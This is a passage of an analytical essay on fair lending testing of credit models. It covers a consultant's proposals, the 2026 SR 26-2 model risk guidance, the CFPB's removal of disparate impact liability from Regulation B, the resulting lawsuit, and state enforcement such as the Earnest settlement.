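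Black and colleagues disagreed with the common industry view that the law bars any use of protected-class data in building a model, but they left the legal argument to other work. Schmidt's consulting practice followed the cautious approach. In 2019, Schmidt and Stephens, describing their own work as outside reviewers, wrote that developers in credit and employment build models without protected traits, and that reviewers receive those traits afterwards to assess disparate impact. This separation suits a firm like theirs, because a lender that keeps the data from its own modellers needs someone else to do the testing.

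The case for testing during development has grown stronger as models have become more complex. A modeller could fairly easily produce a new version of a small, simple model after a bad test result, but a vendor said that for a large one the lender needs two complete modelling teams, one to build the model and another to work out how to fix it. A lawyer complained about how long it took to explain a model to another team well enough for them to test it. The search Schmidt recommends adds to the difficulty, because modellers learn little from testing many candidate models if they never see the results.

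At least one regulator, the federal Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, had also moved towards earlier testing. In a January 2025 publication, which the law firm Troutman discussed in a podcast, the bureau emphasised that lenders should consider fair lending at every stage of building a model, beginning with the choice of data. Schmidt's six steps also begin with the data.

Some lenders were trying compromises when Black and colleagues interviewed them. At some firms, the first line builds the best-performing model it can and only then tests for disparate impact. Other firms specify who in the first line does the testing. At one firm, legal and compliance staff were comfortable with a search that used demographic data only to measure the results.

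These compromises are better than hiding the results. Independence requires someone other than the modellers to check the model, but the modellers can still see what the checker found. SR 11-7 called for independent reviewers, but not for concealing their findings from developers. The risk of disparate treatment justifies keeping protected-class data out of the model and limiting how often modellers can query it. A lender can do both and still show modellers which variables contribute most to a disparity. The second line can then repeat the test with data on applicants the modellers have never used, which would also reveal whether they had tuned the model to the bias tool.

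### Defensive documentation

Black and colleagues found that fair lending work often became "defensive documentation", in which staff spent their time justifying disparities to regulators instead of looking for ways to reduce them.

One engineer gave the example of the racial gap in FICO scores. A lender can justify the gap by citing the higher default rate it has observed among Black borrowers. That establishes a business need but doesn't show whether a fairer model would work as well. Some institutions were comfortable citing projected lost profits or standard industry practice without looking at other models.

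Habit makes the problem worse. In the newsletter, Elicitation described compliance teams that kept using methods regulators had already accepted, even when newer evidence suggested they did not work well. Persuading a regulator to accept a better method took considerable effort and could bring more scrutiny to the firm's other activities.

The legal test may also discourage lenders from searching seriously for less discriminatory alternatives. A lender that finds one, rejects it and files the results creates evidence that a plaintiff could use. If a lender expects its executives to reject fairer models, it therefore has a reason not to search very hard.

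A better record would cover the decision as well as the test. The executive who turns down a fairer model could sign a statement of the remaining disparity, the estimated cost of removing it and the reason for refusing. This would fit what Schmidt told the senators, that a significant factor in the housing crisis of 2008 and 2009 was the lack of accountability for the individuals who made investment decisions.

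## What Schmidt expected of regulators and what they did

An executive has more reason to take such a statement seriously if a regulator is likely to read it. Schmidt wrote for lenders who expected scrutiny from regulators. Over six years, he became less sure that regulators had explained their expectations to those lenders.

### From forecast to request

In 2018 Schmidt and his colleagues described bank regulators as both keen on machine learning and worried about it. Regulators liked its accuracy, which helps lenders avoid pushing loans on people who cannot repay them. They worried that nobody could explain the models and that banks would lack the resources to search for fairer ones. Schmidt and his co-authors predicted that a bank that could explain its models and show a robust search would "be able to pass regulatory challenges". They also wrote that if an alternative reduces the disparate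 impact and keeps the model's quality, "the bank is required to adopt that model", but they cited no statute, case or regulator for this requirement.

By 2024 Schmidt had lost that confidence. In a written answer to Senator Warnock, he complained of "a lack of regulatory clarity around whether this is required", referring to the search. He said it was also unclear which techniques lenders could use and what standard they had to meet. He asked Congress to require the search by law and leave the details to regulators.

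The two positions are compatible, since a bank could have a duty to adopt a fairer model it has found without having a duty to look for one. But this would give banks an incentive not to look. A statutory duty to search would remove that incentive, which may be why Schmidt asked for one rather than for a clearer duty to adopt.

He did not think Congress had much else to add. He told Senator Lummis that existing regulations "already cover 90 percent of it". The figure was not exact, but his written answers suggest what he thought was missing: rules on explaining decisions, a clearer definition of a proxy, the search requirement, and coverage of smaller companies, including the vendors that sell models to lenders. He accepted that small firms could not meet the standards of the largest banks, but he still wanted stricter standards for them and more money for regulators to investigate those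 that fell short.

Schmidt was also pleased with the regulators at the time. He said he could not praise the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB) and the OCC enough, and that the CFPB had taught itself an enormous amount since 2016. New York's Department of Financial Services had just sent a circular to insurers, and he said of it, "I could have written the thing myself and been proud of it". Vanessa Perry, a business professor who testified beside him, was more wary of state rules. She expected them to differ and thought the differences would cause havoc for companies, especially small ones.

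Schmidt liked New York's circular partly because it set out principles. He argued that when regulators prescribe a method, companies design around the wording, and the method soon goes out of date. He also asked for clearer guidance, but he mostly wanted it to clarify companies' duties while leaving them free to choose their methods. For example, he suggested that regulators publish ways to test whether an explanation technique is reliable. Each company could then choose its own technique and show how it did on those tests.

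The interviews by Black and colleagues partly support this view. The CFPB's white paper on estimating race from surnames and addresses gave many lenders a method they felt safe using. Where regulators gave no such guidance, practices varied. One engineer was not sure that any two institutions they had seen tested for bias and searched for alternatives in exactly the same way. Some firms used the freedom to try better methods, while others did as little as possible. Some participants would happily have accepted a fixed number for how much performance to give up. Principles seem to have worked best at firms that already wanted to do the work, so the rest needed an examiner to push them.

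### SR 26-2

The Federal Reserve and OCC, joined by the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), rewrote their guidance in April 2026. The covering letter, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), attributes the changes to fifteen years of supervisory experience, comments from industry and advances in modelling. Like SR 11-7, the new text does not mention discrimination against borrowers, but it changes the definition on which Schmidt's argument rests.

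SR 11-7 defined model risk as the potential for "adverse consequences from decisions based on incorrect or misused model outputs ...". SR 26-2 defines it as "the potential for adverse financial consequences associated with models". Removing error and misuse from the definition helps fairness testing, because the definition can now cover an accurate, properly used model that produces a disparity. But adding the word "financial" hurts it, because harm to an applicant now counts only if it costs the bank money. The agencies also omitted damage to the bank's reputation, which SR 11-7 listed among the possible harms, from their new examples, although they left that list open.

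A discriminatory model can cost a bank money if someone sues or fines the bank, or if the bank turns away people who would have repaid. Fairness therefore still fits inside the definition, but only because discrimination can lead to legal expenses or lost business. The agencies have no counterpart to Schmidt's broader idea of materiality. They judge materiality by a model's purpose and by how much it matters to the bank's business decisions, which a bank might measure by the size of the portfolio.

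The agencies also narrowed the guidance in ways that run against his requests:

- They expect it to matter most to banks with over $30 billion in assets, though a smaller bank with unusually complex models may find it relevant.
- They limited "model" to complex methods, leaving out spreadsheet arithmetic and fixed rules with no statistical, economic or financial theory behind them. Schmidt would probably not miss the spreadsheets, but the fixed rules are a bigger loss. A rule that automatically rejects certain applicants can create a disparity that the score alone does not show.
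- They excluded generative and agentic AI as too new and fast-changing, and told banks to rely on their own governance for it. An ordinary machine learning model for underwriting is still covered.
- They put less weight on independent teams. Validation, they wrote, depends on the rigour of the review "rather than on organizational structure". Schmidt had read SR 11-7 as mainly a document about structure.

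The most important change is that failing to follow the guidance "will not result in supervisory criticism". Under a footnote, regulators can still act against violations of law, and against unsafe or unsound practices that stem from poor management of model risk. If a bank's model violates the Fair Housing Act, its supervisor can therefore still act, but that authority comes from the statute, and the guidance adds little. Schmidt had asked for flexible principles that regulators would enforce, and he got the principles but not the enforcement.

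A bank can still include fairness testing in its model risk management under SR 26-2. The guidance keeps the requirements for effective challenge unchanged. The agencies repeated that building a model is "not purely a technical exercise", and they expect validators to assess and document the main modelling choices, including the selection of data. Validators could raise questions like Schmidt's about the definition of delinquency as part of that assessment.

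The agencies also say that testing may include comparing alternative methods and that validators may benchmark one model against others. As under SR 11-7, these comparisons give a bank a starting point in searching for less discriminatory alternatives (LDAs). For monitoring, the agencies advise further analysis when a bank extends a model beyond its original application, which would catch some of the usage drift that worried Schmidt.

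Outcomes analysis, the comparison of predictions with later events, fits the new definition best. Suppose a model predicts that 20% of the Hispanic borrowers in a risk band will default, and only 14% do. The model is overstating their risk, and the bank is probably rejecting similar people who would have been profitable. A validator can report that as a performance problem with a financial cost, without mentioning fair lending law. But a bank sees defaults only among people it approved, so it learns little about those far below the cutoff. A model can also predict accurately for every group and still produce a low AIR.

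### The removal of disparate impact from Regulation B

Five days after SR 26-2 appeared, federal regulators also reduced the legal expense. Since 1977, Regulation B had stated that Congress intended an "effects test", an older name for disparate impact, to apply to credit. The CFPB's *Equal Credit Opportunity Act (Regulation B)* (2026), a final rule published on April 22, replaced that statement with the position that ECOA "does not authorize disparate-impact liability". The rule took effect on July 21. As background, the CFPB cited an executive order of April 2025 that made it federal policy to eliminate such liability "in all contexts to the maximum degree possible".

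A regulator can change its regulation but not the statute, so what ECOA requires is still an open question. The CFPB reasoned that the Supreme Court has considered antidiscrimination laws one at a time, looking for wording about effects. The Court recognized disparate impact under the employment law at issue in *Griggs* and, in 2015, under the Fair Housing Act. It has never ruled on whether ECOA covers disparate impact, and the CFPB finds no wording about effects in that statute. The 1977 regulation relied on congressional committee reports instead.

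BLDS and SolasAI, the firms through which Schmidt built his career, sued on May 27, 2026, along with Rise Economy, a Californian nonprofit, and the National Fair Housing Alliance, whose president testified alongside Schmidt in 2024. They argue in the National Fair Housing Alliance's *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) that ECOA's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" certain traits already covers effects, because the Supreme Court read the employment law that way in *Griggs* and Congress had that case in mind. They add that bills to confine ECOA to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997.

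Much of the plaintiffs' best evidence concerns what Congress meant and how agencies behaved for fifty years. The CFPB gives this evidence little weight compared with the statute's text, so the outcome may depend on how the judges think statutes should be read. Black and colleagues note that courts have consistently found disparate impact in ECOA. According to the legal blog Consumer Finance Monitor (2026), appeals will probably reach the Supreme Court, whose conservative majority may well side with the CFPB. Schmidt was right to be cautious about ECOA in his Senate testimony.

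The plaintiffs did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so lenders are subject to the rule unless a court sets it aside. A decision is some way off, since the last brief is due on January 12, 2027, according to Consumer Finance Monitor.

Home loans are less affected, because the Fair Housing Act still covers them. But ECOA was the main federal basis for disparate impact claims over credit cards, car loans and personal loans. The National Fair Housing Alliance (2026) said in a press statement that lenders could now use exclusionary models "without any requirement to implement fairer alternatives". That goes too far for mortgages but is about right for a credit card model under the new Regulation B, and it is the reverse of what Schmidt and his co-authors told banks in 2018.

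The CFPB also, in effect, answered Schmidt's request for a clearer distinction between a proxy and a source of disparate impact. Under the new commentary, which the National Fair Housing Alliance quotes, neutral criteria break the law only if they are proxies "designed or applied with the intention of advantaging or disadvantaging individuals" because of a protected trait. A modeller who included Schmidt's variable for where a person shops for clothes only because it predicted default would presumably not break the law. The new distinction is easier to state than the old one, but reviewers can no longer draw it by measuring a correlation.

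The rule may discourage lenders from testing voluntarily. The CFPB expressed concern that disparate impact liability pushes lenders to balance outcomes by race, which could itself be unlawful. BLDS and SolasAI reply that their analyses involve no such balancing, and complain that the CFPB has in effect called their work illegal. According to the National Fair Housing Alliance, comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce warned that lenders might stop looking for disparities for fear of being accused of disparate treatment. Not all of the industry wanted the change. A group whose members include Block, Chime and Upstart praised disparate impact as a "pro-innovation framework". Schmidt had similarly told the senators that fairness and innovation go together.

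In the complaint, BLDS states that the rule removes "the primary incentive" for lenders to hire it to reduce disparate impact risk. BLDS and SolasAI both report that clients have cut spending. SolasAI adds that other companies paused contract talks and that it had to delay raising capital. SolasAI had expected marketing models to be a growth area, but the rule also narrows the ban on discouraging applicants, which no longer covers a lender's choice of where to advertise.

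The firms gave no figures, and because plaintiffs must show an injury to sue, they had an incentive to make the damage sound serious. Still, the claim is plausible, and it raises a problem for Schmidt's proposal. If lenders saw fairness tests as a normal part of validating a model, a change in discrimination law should not have hurt demand so quickly, but his own firms' position is that most of the demand came from the law.

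Schmidt's own view of this is harder to establish. Democracy Forward's *Fair Housing and Lending Advocates Sue CFPB Over New Rule*, the plaintiffs' joint press release, quotes the heads of the two nonprofits and two of the lawyers' organisations, but nobody from BLDS or SolasAI.

### When examiners stop asking

The way fair lending law is enforced matters more here than the wording of Regulation B. Bank regulators can send examiners into a lender and ask to see its testing even if they suspect nothing, whereas employment regulators mostly wait for a worker to complain. Black and colleagues found that these examinations drove fairness work more than lawsuits did. One vendor said of lenders, "They do it because they're afraid of regulation." A lawyer at one lender said the staff worried more about regulators "because we go through fair lending exams all the time". The firm searched for less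 discriminatory models and kept careful records of the search, the lawyer said, more to avoid an unpleasant examination than out of fear of litigation.

Examiners also influenced what lenders left out of their testing. One engineer said firms tested credit models mostly for race and sex and had little interest in the other protected classes, because regulators seemed satisfied.

That pressure began to ease a year before the new Regulation B, when the CFPB announced in a memo that it would not pursue bias assessments "based solely on statistical evidence". Disparate impact testing relies on statistical evidence, so Black and colleagues concluded that the memo essentially ended that kind of review. In July 2025 the OCC, the other agency Schmidt had singled out for praise, told its examiners to stop examining banks for disparate impact. The law firm Cooley's summary, *CFPB Finalizes Significant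 Changes to Regulation B* (2026), describes the rule as part of this series of moves to curb fair lending supervision and enforcement.

A hypothetical example shows the effect on a lender's decisions. Suppose a fairer model would reduce a lender's profit by $2 million a year, and the executive in charge thinks keeping the current model carries a 10% yearly chance of a $30 million penalty. The expected penalty is $3 million a year, so adopting the fairer model makes financial sense. If the executive now puts the chance at 2%, the expected penalty falls to $600,000 and keeping the current model makes more financial sense, even though neither model has changed and each would turn away as many people as before.

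Fair lending teams lose some of their influence in that situation. One lawyer told Black and colleagues that the team would cite each new settlement to coworkers as a reason to raise standards. Fewer settlements give the team fewer chances to make that case. The tests themselves may well continue at large lenders, because the teams already exist and much of the calculation is easy to repeat. The search for alternatives is more at risk because it takes more time and ends in an argument with the business side over accuracy.

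Private lawsuits are unlikely to make up for reduced supervision, because a rejected applicant cannot see the model or other people's results, while an examiner can ask for both. The interviews show why lenders tested for fairness, but not how many have since stopped. They also show that relying on supervision is risky, because examiners have wide discretion and a new administration can redirect them without changing any law. A later administration could tell them to ask the old questions again, but a lender that had dismissed its testing staff would need time to recover.

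### The states

Some states still have strict antidiscrimination rules. American Banker's *CFPB finalizes new ECOA rule in major fair lending pivot* lists California, Massachusetts and New Jersey among them, and describes the result for banks as "a compliance minefield".

In July 2025 the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student loan company. The state alleged that Earnest had failed to test its underwriting models for disparate impact, and had used a variable, the average default rate of borrowers from the applicant's college, that penalised Black and Hispanic applicants. Earnest agreed to set up a governance system for its models that included fair lending tests. This is close to what Schmidt proposed, and it applied to the kind of company he thought federal rules had neglected. But it came from a state attorney general enforcing discrimination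 and consumer protection law, rather than from a bank supervisor applying model risk guidance.

A lender that operates nationally now has to choose between building one model that satisfies the strictest state and building several models for different states. A single model would apply some of Massachusetts's standards to borrowers elsewhere. If the lender built several, borrowers would get only the protection their own state's law requires, and the validation work would multiply, which is roughly the havoc Perry predicted.
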